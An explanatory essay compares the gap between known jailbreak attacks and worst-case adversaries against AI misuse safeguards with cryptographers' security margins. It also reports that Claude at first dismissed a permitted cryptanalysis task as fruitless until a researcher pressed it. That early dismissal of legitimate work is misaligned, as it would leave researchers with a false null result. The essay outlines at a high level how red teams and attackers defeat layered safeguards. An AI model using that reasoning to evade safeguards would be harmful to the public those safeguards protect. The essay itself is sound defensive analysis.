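# Estimating the gap between the best known attacks and worst-case adversaries in AI safety claims

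## What is the gap between the best known attack and the worst-case adversary?

When a company says that its AI system resists misuse, the evidence usually comes from testers who tried to make the system do something forbidden and either failed or needed a lot of effort. The company reports how often they succeeded and how much effort it took, but only for the attacks they thought to try. A criminal group may know a better attack, keep trying for longer, or start next year with tools that do not exist today. The gap between the best known attack and the worst-case adversary is the difference between what the testers achieved and what the strongest attacker could achieve. A safety claim has to allow for this gap, but nobody can measure it directly because the strongest attack may be one that nobody has seen.

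### An assistant with safeguards

Suppose a company sells access to an AI assistant that knows enough biology to help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a hypothetical case much like this one. Their developer trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests and adds classifiers, which are separate programs that read every request and every answer and block the harmful ones. It also checks customers' identities, bans accounts that keep asking suspicious questions, and pays outsiders who report new weaknesses. Any measure intended to make an attack fail is a defence. On a deployed AI model the usual word is safeguard, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* define as a technical intervention that prevents users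 from eliciting harmful information or actions. (The institute is the British government body that tests leading models.)

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and resources they have. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the attacker is a novice, one person with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000. The novice uses the assistant through an ordinary account and can type anything into it. An attack is anything the novice does to get the forbidden help. Most attacks on assistants are jailbreaks, inputs that make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works on nearly every request, so an attacker who has one can keep asking questions as though there were no safeguards.

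To find such weaknesses before real attackers do, the developer uses a red team, a group of people or programs that attack the system on the developer's behalf. In the example, each member tries to get answers to a fixed set of dangerous requests, and the developer records how many the system answered against the hours spent.

A common summary of such work is the attack success rate, which is easy to misread. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that published rates generally count the share of goals reached, not the share of attempts that worked, and that some researchers count a goal as reached if one attempt in several hundred succeeded. A rate therefore means little without the number of attempts made per goal. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a rate of 5.4% for Claude Fable 5, against 56.6% for the earlier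 Claude Opus 4.8. According to SC Media, the attacker was an automated program that worked across 400 turns and could rewind the conversation whenever the model blocked it. Rates measured this way are not comparable with rates from single prompts.

Finally, the developer assembles its evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system's risk in a given setting is below a stated level. One premise of Clymer and colleagues' argument is that red team members are, on average, more competent than individual novices. This is plausible with well-paid professionals on the team, but a novice can also use jailbreaks that other people find. Many more people can look for jailbreaks after release, and Clymer and colleagues note that someone who means no harm may find one and share it. The developer in their argument therefore keeps testing after release and buys jailbreaks on black markets,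 as a novice might.

### The gap as a ratio

To define the gap, fix a threat model and a criterion of success. Let C_known be the expected cost of the cheapest attack that evaluators know of, and let C* be the lowest expected cost of any attack that the threat model allows. The known attacks are a subset of the allowed ones, and the minimum over a larger set cannot be higher than the minimum over a part of it. Hence

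C* ≤ C_known,

and the gap is the ratio C_known / C*. Its base-2 logarithm gives the gap in bits, so that each bit is a factor of two. If the best known attack costs $100,000 and the worst-case adversary could do the same for $100, the gap is a factor of 1,000, or about 10 bits. At zero bits the evaluators have already found the best attack there is, though they would have no way of telling.

An attack here must mean the whole procedure, including the search, starting from what the threat model lets the attacker know. Otherwise C* would always be the budget for a single query, since someone could in principle type the right words by luck. We can also fix the budget and compare success rates. The inequality then reverses, and the worst-case adversary's success rate is at least as high as that of the best known attack.

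What counts as a successful attack needs to be defined as carefully as the cost. SC Media reported that a public bounty programme held before Claude Fable 5's release on June 9, 2026 drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work, and produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked on particular tasks. Within three days of the release, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got round the safeguards, and it placed export controls on the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks into minor, narrow harmful and universal ones, and classes Amazon's as minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert who had read the Amazon report, also thought the government's reaction was disproportionate, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The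 episode left C_known unchanged if success means a universal jailbreak, but if getting any blocked behaviour counts, it added an attack that Anthropic's own officials described as relatively simple.

### Successful and failed attacks

A successful attack sets an upper limit on C*. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested four leading models with random combinations of 67 known jailbreak techniques. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker using this toolkit would spend about $58 on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on more than 75% of the requests in at least one dangerous field. For those two models, C* can be no higher than these amounts.

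The same search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's plain-language summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the likely cost of finding one this way, if one exists, at more than $14,000. That figure bounds the cost of one search procedure. It is not a lower bound on C*, because an attacker could also use methods that adjust the attack to the target's responses, and Timm and colleagues left out all such methods.

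Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that seeing a system fail shows that it is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because security is a claim about the future and the bad event may not have happened yet. A successful attack at cost c proves that C* ≤ c, while a failed attack proves only that one attack, with one budget, did not work on that occasion, and nothing about better attacks.

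Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype defence that 183 people attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, with up to $15,000 on offer. None of them found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demonstration of the technique, with eight forbidden questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration does not refute the earlier result, because Anthropic had changed the system in between and an automatic grader told participants whether their answers were good enough, which a real attacker would have to learn by trying to use them. Still, anyone who had taken the first test as proof that this kind of defence had no universal jailbreak would have been proved wrong within weeks.

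For a fixed system, then, C_known can only fall as more people look for attacks, but it can rise from one system to the next. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. That is about 5 bits of progress against the attacks the institute knows. Whether the gap grew or shrank over those months depends on how C* changed, which nobody observed.

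### Four sources of the gap

Attackers may make more attempts than the testers did. If each try has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of k tries works is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries. They also tested Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta, on 160 requests that other researchers had labelled harmful. Those researchers had sent each request once, undisguised, and counted 31% as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues drew fifty answers to each request, at a setting that makes answers more varied, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. The two groups judged success with different tools, so the comparison is rough.

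Better methods are another source of the gap. FAR.AI's random search tried 1,000 combinations of techniques and found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts then built 500 combinations from the same techniques, of which 385 were universal for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Not counting the experts' time, their success rate per combination was about 12 times as high for Grok and 26 times as high for Gemini (3.6 and 4.7 bits). A red team that had stopped at random search would have overstated the number of tries an attacker needs by those factors.

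An attacker may also have more access or information than the testers had. Someone who holds a copy of a model can retrain it to drop its refusals. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) counts this among the stronger attacks that newer threat models permit. Davies found open-weight models, which anyone can download, 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones, though part of that difference may come from weaker safeguards rather than access. The grader in Anthropic's demonstration is an example of extra information. Extra access counts toward the gap only if the threat model allows it, so a stolen copy of the assistant matters only to a safety case that includes theft.

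The last source of the gap is time. On February 17, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A company that finished its tests in 2025 could hardly have included it, but if its system was still in service that spring, attackers could read about the technique. A threat model for a deployed system therefore needs an end date. Time can also help the defender. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, and each retraining may raise C* again.

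This division is a way to account for the gap. One can start from the testers' result and relax one condition at a time, first the number of tries, then the methods, then the access, then the date, and record how much less effort the easiest attack takes after each step. Measured in bits, the four reductions add up to the whole gap, because each step begins where the previous one ended. The size of each reduction depends on the order, since the sources interact. For example, some methods work only with a copy of the model's internals. With automation, extra tries take almost no effort, and feedback from a grader lets the attacker use earlier tries to guide later ones.

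### Why averages do not answer the question

Millions of harmless conversations are weak evidence that a model is safe against an attacker, who searches for failures that ordinary users aren't looking for. Even an average over hostile inputs can mislead. In one of Anthropic's tests, 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time once classifiers guarded it. That is a large improvement, but roughly 440 prompts still worked, and an attacker who finds one of them can keep using it.

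The same holds for kinds of request. Davies said in his talk that the Security Institute needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. The mean, a little over two and a half hours, is too low for an attacker who wants help with biological misuse and too high for one who would accept any harmful output. Attackers can also switch to another company's model, so a $58 jailbreak for one model matters even to someone another model has refused, provided the jailbroken model is good enough for the task.

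Sharing a jailbreak lowers the cost per attacker. About 13,960 people tried Anthropic's demonstration and one entry produced a universal jailbreak, a success rate of about 0.007%. If the finders had posted it online, many of the others could have used it the next day, with no change in the system. If a jailbreak costs F to find and u to use, n people who share it pay F/n + u each. A $14,000 search split among a thousand people costs each of them $14, plus the cost of use. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity makes the same distinction between finding and using, with separate scores for how easily an attacker can obtain a technique and how much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.

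### Estimates and proofs

Nobody can observe C*, so any bound on it must be inferred. An estimate is based on evidence such as the record of past attacks on similar systems, the rate at which success grows with the number of tries, or the results of weaker attackers. It gives a probable range, which is more reliable the more closely the tested attackers resemble future ones.

A proof shows, given its assumptions, that no attack in a stated set can succeed, or that none can succeed with less than a stated amount of resources. Herley's example is the claim that random passwords of more than 40 characters are safe against guessing. This claim follows from an assumption about how many guesses an attacker can make, not from observation. If such an assumption is false, a successful attack will reveal the error, but perhaps only after the damage is done.

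How much a proof can cover depends on whether researchers can specify the set of possible attacks. Research on image classifiers, programs that label pictures, often assumed that an attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and researchers could devise defences with proofs against attacks limited in this way. Rando and colleagues observe that research on language models almost always lets the attacker enter any text, and that "harmful" output has no formal definition. They see little hope of building defences on principled foundations under those conditions, so claims about assistants like the one above rest mostly on estimates.

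## How do cryptographers set a margin against attacks nobody has found?

Cryptographers have faced the same uncertainty for decades, because nobody has proved that the ciphers in daily use are hard to break. People trust these ciphers because good analysts have tried and failed to break them, and because the designers made them stronger than the known attacks required. To set this margin, cryptographers break weakened versions of a cipher, extrapolate how fast attacks have become more efficient, or estimate the resources each attack would need under the assumptions most favorable to the attacker.

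### Security levels

A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, which is a string of bits. An attacker can always try every key, however good the cipher's design. For a 128-bit key, this brute-force search covers 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. The security level is the base-2 logarithm of C_known, the work that the best known attack needs. For a cipher with a 128-bit key, it starts at 128 bits and falls when somebody finds a shortcut. An attack that takes 2^100 steps lowers the level to 100 bits and cuts the attacker's work by a factor of 2^28, or about 270 million. The level doesn't measure C*, which may be lower than C_known.

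### Breaking a weaker version

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher, applies ten rounds of encryption when the key has 128 bits. Each round substitutes and mixes the bytes of the message and adds key material. Nobody can break all ten rounds in any useful sense, so analysts attack versions with fewer. *Make AES great again!* (Keller, 2018) lists the security level of each version: 10 bits for four rounds, 22 for five, 42 for six and 99 for seven. No known attack on eight rounds does much better than brute force, so the security margin is three rounds.

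The levels also roughly double with each added round. Keller cites cryptographers' folklore that the level of a good cipher should grow exponentially with the number of rounds, whereas the level of DES, the American standard before AES, grows only linearly. The doubling gives some reason, though not proof, to expect the eighth round to be much harder to break than the seventh.

Analysts do have an attack on all ten rounds, which takes 2^126.2 steps instead of 2^128. Aumasson (2019), in *Too Much Crypto*, argues that running it would in practice take more work than brute force, and the usual count of broken rounds stays at seven. That count did not change in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a seven-round attack 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones.

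Aumasson considers an attack on a reduced-round version of a cipher good news for the designer, because it means that skilled people spent time on the cipher and got only part of the way. He thinks the worst case is a cipher with no published attacks, even on reduced versions, since it may have had too little attention.

Analysts use the same method on ChaCha, a cipher that protects many internet connections, and on the hash functions BLAKE2 and SHA-3, which condense a file into a short fingerprint. Some of the attacks below are distinguishers, which only tell a function's output apart from random output. The figures come from Aumasson's paper and his later review, *6 years after too much crypto* (Aumasson, 2025).

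| Design | Rounds specified | Rounds attacked on paper | Rounds attacked in practice | Rounds Aumasson proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 7 (key recovery) | 6 | 9 |
| ChaCha | 20 | 7 (key recovery) | 5 | 8 |
| BLAKE2b | 12 | 8.5 (distinguisher on a component) | none of note | 8 |
| SHA-3 | 24 | 18 (distinguisher) | 5 | 10 |

### How many spare rounds are enough?

In 2009 five cryptographers announced a practical attack on ten of the fourteen rounds of AES-256 and a nearly practical one on eleven. Both attacks required messages encrypted under several keys related in a specific way. In *Another New AES Attack*, the security expert Bruce Schneier saw no reason to panic or to replace AES, but he thought its safety margin was much thinner than people had believed. His rule was that a cipher should have two or three times as many rounds as cryptographers can break. He suggested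 16 rounds for AES-128, 20 for AES-192 and 28 for AES-256, and repeated the advice in *New Attack on AES* (Schneier, 2011).

AES-128 has ten rounds, only 1.4 times the seven that analysts have broken. ChaCha's ratio is 2.9, which comfortably meets Schneier's rule. Even in cryptography, the size of the margin depends on what counts as a break. SHA-3's 24 rounds are nearly five times the five that analysts can break in practice, but only 1.3 times the 18 on which a distinguisher works.

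Aumasson thinks the margins are mostly too large. Designers choose a high number of rounds because they don't want their cipher to be broken during a public competition, and afterwards nobody lowers it, even when twenty years of analysis have made little progress against the design. The designers of SHA-3 raised the number of rounds from 18 to 24 because of an attack that would take about 2^1024 steps, which is far more than the number of atoms in the universe (about 2^266). He estimates that his ten-round version of SHA-3 would run 2.4 times as fast.

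Aumasson's case depends on the difference between theoretical attacks and attacks that somebody could run. The seven-round AES attack of 2013 takes 2^99 encryptions, but it also needs 2^100 bytes of storage, about 270 million times the capacity of all the hard drives shipped in 2016. Anyone able to build on that scale could use the hardware for brute force instead. With 2^28 processors in parallel, searching 2^128 keys takes as long as 2^100 steps on one processor. Aumasson therefore grades attacks by the resources they actually need. He would call a cipher "broken" if an attack takes around 2^80 steps, and "wounded" at around 2^100, where further improvement might make the attack practical. A cipher with a 256-bit key and a 2^220-step attack would be merely "attacked", which calls for no action.

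In his talk on the paper, Aumasson addressed the objection that a better attack may turn up. He replied that this objection applies to any number of rounds, and that the record of these particular ciphers suggests a better attack is unlikely. He also argues in *Too much crypto™ II* (Aumasson, 2022) that anyone able to run a 2^100-step attack has easier ways into a system than breaking its encryption.

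ChaCha is the best test of the dispute so far, and it gives some support to both sides. Between 2016 and 2025, the number of steps needed for the best published attack fell from 2^238 to 2^148 for seven rounds, and from 2^127 to 2^57 for six. Nobody has published an attack on eight rounds, so Aumasson's proposal has survived. But if a designer in 2016 had settled for six rounds because 2^127 steps was plainly impossible, the computation would now take minutes on a small cluster of graphics processors. The cipher's remaining protection would be that the attacker must also collect about 2^61 bytes of output. In this case, a margin of one round beyond the best published attack held up better than a margin of 40 or 50 bits on a version that analysts had already attacked.

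Spare rounds make a cipher slower, which can also reduce security. *BACKPORT, FROMGIT*, the note accompanying the code that added a 12-round variant of ChaCha to Linux, explains that 20 rounds were too slow for some cheap phones and that slow encryption risks being switched off altogether. Daniel Bernstein (2025), who designed ChaCha, still recommends 20 rounds except where speed requires 12 or 8.

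### Extrapolating the cost of attacks

The security of RSA, an older system for encryption and digital signatures, depends on how hard it is to split a large number into its two prime factors. RSA has no rounds to add, so the only way to strengthen it is to use a larger number, which means a longer key. Factoring has become steadily easier, so a key has to be long enough to resist the attacks that will exist in the final year it protects something. Around 2000, Lenstra and Verheul worked out the required lengths in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*.

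They started from a judgement that DES, with its 56-bit key, was good enough for commercial use until 1982. Breaking it took about 500,000 Mips Years, where a Mips Year is a year's work for a minicomputer of the late 1970s. They then assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. The amount of work that is safely out of reach in year y is then

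W(y) = 5 × 10^5 × 2^((y − 1982)/1.5) × 2^((y − 1982)/10) Mips Years.

For 2026 the exponents are 29.3 and 4.4, which add up to 33.7 doublings since 1982 and give a W of 7.14 × 10^15. A cipher whose best attack is brute force needs one more bit of key for each doubling, so the key length rises from 56 bits to 90.

RSA needs a further assumption, because factoring methods improve as well. Lenstra and Verheul assumed that they become twice as effective every 18 months, as they roughly had over the previous 25 years. The known running time of the best method, the number field sieve, is approximately proportional to

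L(n) = exp(1.9229 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)),

where n is the number to factor. In 1999 researchers had factored a 512-bit number in less than 10^4 Mips Years. From 1999 to 2026 the assumed improvement in methods is another 18 doublings. A key for 2026 must therefore be 7.14 × 10^15 × 2^18 / 10^4, or about 1.9 × 10^17, times as hard to factor as that 512-bit number was with the methods of 1999. Solving for the length gives 2,236 bits.

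The table shows, for each key length, the last year Lenstra and Verheul would have trusted it and the year somebody publicly factored a number of that length. *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) dates the 768-bit record. UC San Diego reported the 829-bit record, and *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors Weis found with Claude's help.

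| Key length in bits | Trusted until about | Publicly factored | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1985 | 1999 | 14 |
| 768 | 1994 | 2009 | 15 |
| 829 | 1996 | 2020 | 24 |
| 896 | 1998 | 2026 | 28 |

Some delay is intended, since a key should become untrusted well before anyone can break it. But the delay has doubled, which suggests that the assumptions overestimated attackers. The amount of computing needed for the 829-bit record also suggests this. Under Lenstra and Verheul's assumptions, the record should have taken about 23,000 Mips Years in 2020, or 51 years on their reference machine, a 450 MHz Pentium II. It took 2,700 years of computing on modern processor cores, each much faster than a Pentium II. The error made the formula more cautious about key size. It would have retired 2,048-bit keys after 2022, but they remain the recommended minimum, with a security level of 107 bits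 according to Cook, in *New RSA number factored*.

Other extrapolations have erred in the opposite direction. UC San Diego's *New Record Set for Cracking Encryption Keys* says that the 795-bit record of 2019 took much less computing than earlier records or Moore's law had led people to expect. Progress is also uneven. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the 829-bit record stood for six years before two new ones were set within 16 days in September 2026, the second on idle graphics processors. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes the jump to faster engineering, not new mathematics, and estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit key is still about 3.5 × 10^10 times harder than the record.

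Public records are a poor guide to what secret organisations can do. Lenstra and Verheul assume that unpublished work is many years ahead. They report that after Mike Wiener presented a design for a million-dollar machine to break DES in 3.5 hours, somebody offered him a similar machine, already five years old, for 85% of the price. Trend lines also can't account for what Lenstra and Verheul call "a single bright idea", like the attack that suddenly broke a whole family of ciphers based on the knapsack problem in the 1980s.

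### Costing attacks in the attacker's favour

Lenstra and Verheul also added caution by deliberately underestimating the work in most attacks. For example, the last stage of factoring a large number was hard to spread over many computers, and some people took this as a reason to accept shorter keys. Lenstra and Verheul did not, because they expected somebody to solve the problem.

Designers of lattice-based encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, have a standard way to set a margin, which is to underestimate the work an attack requires. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and to break the encryption an attacker has to find an unusually short step from one point to another. The usual attack improves its description of the grid by repeatedly solving smaller versions of the same problem, in blocks of some dimension β. The designer works out how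 large β must be for the attack to succeed, then counts only the work of solving a single block, estimated at 2^(0.292β) steps, or about 2^117 for β = 400. The estimate leaves out the many other blocks, the smaller factors in the running time, and the memory required, although the fastest methods would have to store about 2^83 vectors at that block size.

A real attack would therefore need more resources than the estimate. If somebody later finds a way to use less memory or solve fewer blocks, the estimate still holds, because the designer never relied on those requirements for security. Ignoring memory makes an attack look better than it is, which is Aumasson's complaint about attacks on paper, but for a designer that is the safer error. The method does not protect against a faster way to solve each block. If the constant fell from 0.292 to 0.25, the security level would drop from 117 bits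 to 100. The method also fails if the particular lattice has a hidden weakness, such as the symmetry that Claude found in 2026 in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme.

### A reduced-round test for an AI system

A developer could remove layers from the safeguarded assistant in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, much as a cryptanalyst removes rounds from a cipher. The red team would attack the bare model, then the model with refusal training, then the model with refusal training and classifiers, and so on up to the full system. At each stage, they would record the universal jailbreak that took the least effort. If they broke every version except the full system, their failure at the last stage would be stronger evidence that the full system is hard to break, because they would have shown that they can break something close to it.

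Analysts also make the attacker's task easier by granting unrealistic powers, such as access to encryptions under related keys, or by accepting a lesser goal, such as distinguishing the cipher's output from random data. An AI red team could similarly be shown the classifier's score for each attempt or be exempted from account bans. It could also count a single answer that should have been blocked as a success, even if the safety case concerns universal jailbreaks.

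Anthropic's test with machine-written jailbreaks gives two points on a curve of this kind, one without the classifiers and one with them. Adding the classifiers cut the success rate by a factor of about 20, or 4.3 bits. But the test used a fixed set of prompts, so it doesn't measure how well an attacker could do by adapting to the classifiers. Cryptanalysts design a new attack for each number of rounds, and a proper test would likewise need a new effort against each version of the system. Unlike the rounds of a cipher, the safeguards are all different, so it matters which ones are missing, and three removable safeguards give eight versions to test.

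### Where the comparison fails

An extra round greatly multiplies the attacker's work, but an extra safeguard may add very little. Adding the seventh round to AES raises the work from 42 bits to 99. For safeguards, suppose two layers each take 100 tries to get past. If they fail independently and the attacker learns only whether an attempt got through both, getting past the pair takes about 10,000 tries. If the attacker can see which layer blocked an attempt, it may be possible to beat each layer separately and combine the results, which takes about 200 tries. If the same disguise works on both, which is plausible when both read the same text, the second layer adds nothing and the total stays at 100. The same two layers could therefore provide 13.3, 7.6 or 6.6 bits of security, and finding out which requires attacking them together.

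AI developers also have no equivalent to adding rounds to a cipher. A cipher's designer who is worried about the margin can specify more rounds and knows roughly how much they will slow the cipher. An AI developer can make a classifier stricter, but this blocks more legitimate customers, and no one has established how much harder it makes an attack.

Confidence in a cipher also depends on who has tried to break it and for how long. The full specification of AES has been public since 1998, and analysts still attack the same cipher. AI developers keep many details of their safeguards secret and change them often (daily, in Clymer and colleagues' example), so years of failed attacks can't accumulate against one fixed target. A Lenstra–Verheul formula for jailbreaks would need a long record of attack costs on comparable systems, which doesn't exist yet.

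Cryptographic margins differ from those of AI safeguards most in scale. John Kelsey of the American standards institute NIST, whom Aumasson quotes, compared going from an 80-bit to a 128-bit key search with going from a mission to Mars to a mission to Alpha Centauri. An attack on a 128-bit key can improve a millionfold and remain impossible. If each try counts as one step, FAR.AI's random search puts Grok 4.5 at about 4 bits and Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 6. Even for the best-defended models, a thousandfold improvement could cut the cost of a search from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of dollars. Aumasson can dismiss many attacks as physically impossible, but a developer whose safeguards cost thousands of dollars to beat has to consider whether attackers can afford that.

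Estimating an attack's cost on assumptions that favour the attacker is the easiest of the three methods to borrow, because it needs neither an adjustable parameter nor a long record. A developer can give the red team the classifier scores, lift the account bans and report the cost of the attack without the experts' wages. Attackers without those advantages would have to spend more on the same attack, but they might spend less if they know a better method, just as a better formula for the block would lower the lattice estimate.

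## How often have attackers overtaken cryptographic estimates?

A published cipher does not change, so an attack found today would have worked just as well when the cipher was designed. Analysts can therefore measure past gaps. If the best known attack was once estimated to take 2^100 steps and somebody later finds one that takes 2^80, the gap at the time of the first estimate was at least 20 bits. Cryptography has decades of such before-and-after figures, and in a few cases it was later revealed that somebody had already known the better attack at the time of the first estimate.

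### Attacks that somebody kept secret

An IBM team designed DES, the American encryption standard of 1977, with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. The public could read the algorithm but not the reasons for its details, and many people suspected a hidden weakness. Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, gave the reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He wrote that IBM knew by 1974 of a method that outsiders later named differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and follows the difference from round to round. The same key bits enter both encryptions, so they cancel out when the attacker compares them.

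The DES team designed the cipher to resist differential cryptanalysis. Each round sends the data through small lookup tables, and the team chose tables in which a given change in input produces a given change in output at most a quarter of the time. They also wired the rounds so that any pattern of differences must pass through at least 1.6 tables per round on average, or about 19 tables over twelve rounds. If the tables behave independently, a pair of messages follows the whole pattern with a probability of at most (1/4)^19, or 2^−38, so the attacker needs hundreds of billions of pairs.

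IBM kept this secret after talks with the NSA, because the method worked against many ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage if it were published. Academic researchers rediscovered it between 1988 and 1990. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir broke versions of DES with up to 15 of its 16 rounds faster than by trying every key. They later broke all 16 rounds with 2^47.2 chosen messages, compared with 2^56 possible keys, a difference of 8.8 bits. Coppersmith objects to comparing the two numbers directly, because the attacker would have to get a machine that holds the secret key to encrypt 1.6 × 10^14 messages, which is much harder than doing as many computations on their own computers.

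Coppersmith was defending his own work, but outsiders had already recovered several of the design rules from the published tables. If his account is right, keeping the attack secret did DES users little harm, because the cipher's designers knew about the attack and built DES to resist it. Users of other ciphers did not have that protection. For about 15 years, anyone who judged a cipher by the open literature left out a whole class of attacks.

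The secret attackers behind Flame were not ahead. Security researchers discovered this spying software in the Middle East in May 2012. It spread by posing as a Microsoft update, using a digital signature its makers had forged by exploiting MD5, a hash function from 1991. They prepared two certificates with different contents and the same MD5 fingerprint, had Microsoft's system sign the harmless one, and moved the signature to the other.

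CWI, the Dutch institute where Marc Stevens had worked on such forgeries, announced that Flame used a completely new variant of his attack. Fillinger and Stevens later reconstructed the variant in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*. They estimated that it took about 2^49.3 MD5 computations, or 40,000 hours on one processor core, which is about 27 times as many computations as the 2^44.55 needed by the best public attack, from 2009. They found clear signs of expertise but none of superior techniques. Stevens said in eWeek's *Flame Malware's Forged Certificate Suggests Nation-State Effort* that the variant may have been in development before June 2009, so its makers may not have been behind public research when they started.

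Without any shortcut, the forgery would have taken 2^64.85 computations. An anonymous reviewer of the reconstruction remarked that nobody would design a new attack if they could run that search, which suggests a limit on the computing power of what was almost certainly a government. The inference is shaky, because Flame's makers also didn't use free public tools that would have worked. Nor did they need to know more than the public did. Researchers had produced MD5 collisions in 2004, and Microsoft had been replacing MD5 since at least 2008 but had overlooked one licensing service.

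### The collapse of SIKE

SIKE let two parties agree on a secret key and was meant to withstand quantum computers. Its underlying scheme dates from 2011. Castryck and Decru's *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2023) reports that the best general attack took about p^(1/4) steps, where p is the prime number that sets the size of the system. That comes to about 2^108 steps for the smallest proposed version, which has a 434-bit prime. NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* describes the intended strength as roughly that of AES-128.

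On July 5, 2022, NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition for post-quantum standards. Twenty-five days later, Castryck and Decru posted an attack that broke the 434-bit version in about an hour on a single processor core. An hour is about 2^43 clock cycles, so the gap between the best known attack and a worst-case adversary had been at least 65 bits.

Larger keys would not have helped. By the old estimate, the version with a 751-bit prime was 2^79 times as hard to break as the smallest version. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) reports that breaking it takes about 20 hours, which makes it only about 20 times as hard to break as the smallest.

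The attack combined a theorem from pure mathematics with extra information that the two parties send each other, according to the abstract reprinted in *SIKE Broken* (Schneier, 2022). Analysts had already broken versions with unusual parameters, which gave some warning. A second team found such an attack independently (*A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*), although one of its members had worked with Castryck and Decru on a related project. At least two groups therefore had the idea at about the same time, after eleven years in which nobody published it.

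### What AI found in 2026

HAWK is a digital signature scheme presented in December 2022. NIST advanced it to the third round of review in May 2026 but warned about its "relatively novel security assumptions", according to a correspondent who quoted the warning in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). To recover a HAWK key, an attacker must find a hidden transformation between two lattices. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown in *HAWK* that anyone who knew one non-obvious symmetry of the lattice could work in half the dimension, which would halve the security level. They did not know of a symmetry that an attacker could use.

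Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a key-recovery attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert on lattices. The number system behind HAWK has three simple mirror symmetries. Straznickas and Weis report in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that earlier attacks of this kind had used only one of them. Claude used another, which reduced the block size β for HAWK-512 from 452 to 257. The standard formula of 2^(0.292β) steps for solving a single block was sound, but the designers had put too large a β into it. With the new β, the formula gives 2^75 steps, down from 2^132.

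Anthropic estimates the work needed to break HAWK-256, the smallest version, at 2^38, where analysts had expected 2^64. Other ways of counting the work give a gap of 22 to 24 bits instead of 26. The Hacker News (2026) reports an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. HAWK-256 was only a practice target, and the two versions meant for use are still impractical to break. The HAWK team nevertheless withdrew the scheme on July 29, the day after Anthropic published the attack, because doubling the parameters would have made it uncompetitive.

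The AES result is smaller. A 2013 attack on seven rounds took 2^99 steps and required guessing nine bytes of the key. Claude found a way to avoid guessing one of them. Nasr and Carlini report in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* that the new attack takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 steps. It is hardly any closer to being practical, because the attacker must still get the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages.

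In its first runs, Claude refused to take the task seriously and reported that there was nothing easy to find in the most studied block cipher. A researcher kept telling it to look for something new, and some days later it came up with the central idea of the attack. If Anthropic had stopped after the first runs, it would have recorded a null result even though Claude was capable of finding the attack.

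Anthropic also reports much larger gains on ciphers that fewer people have studied. The best published attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a standard cipher for small devices, took 2^86 work. Claude's attack runs in under an hour on a desktop computer.

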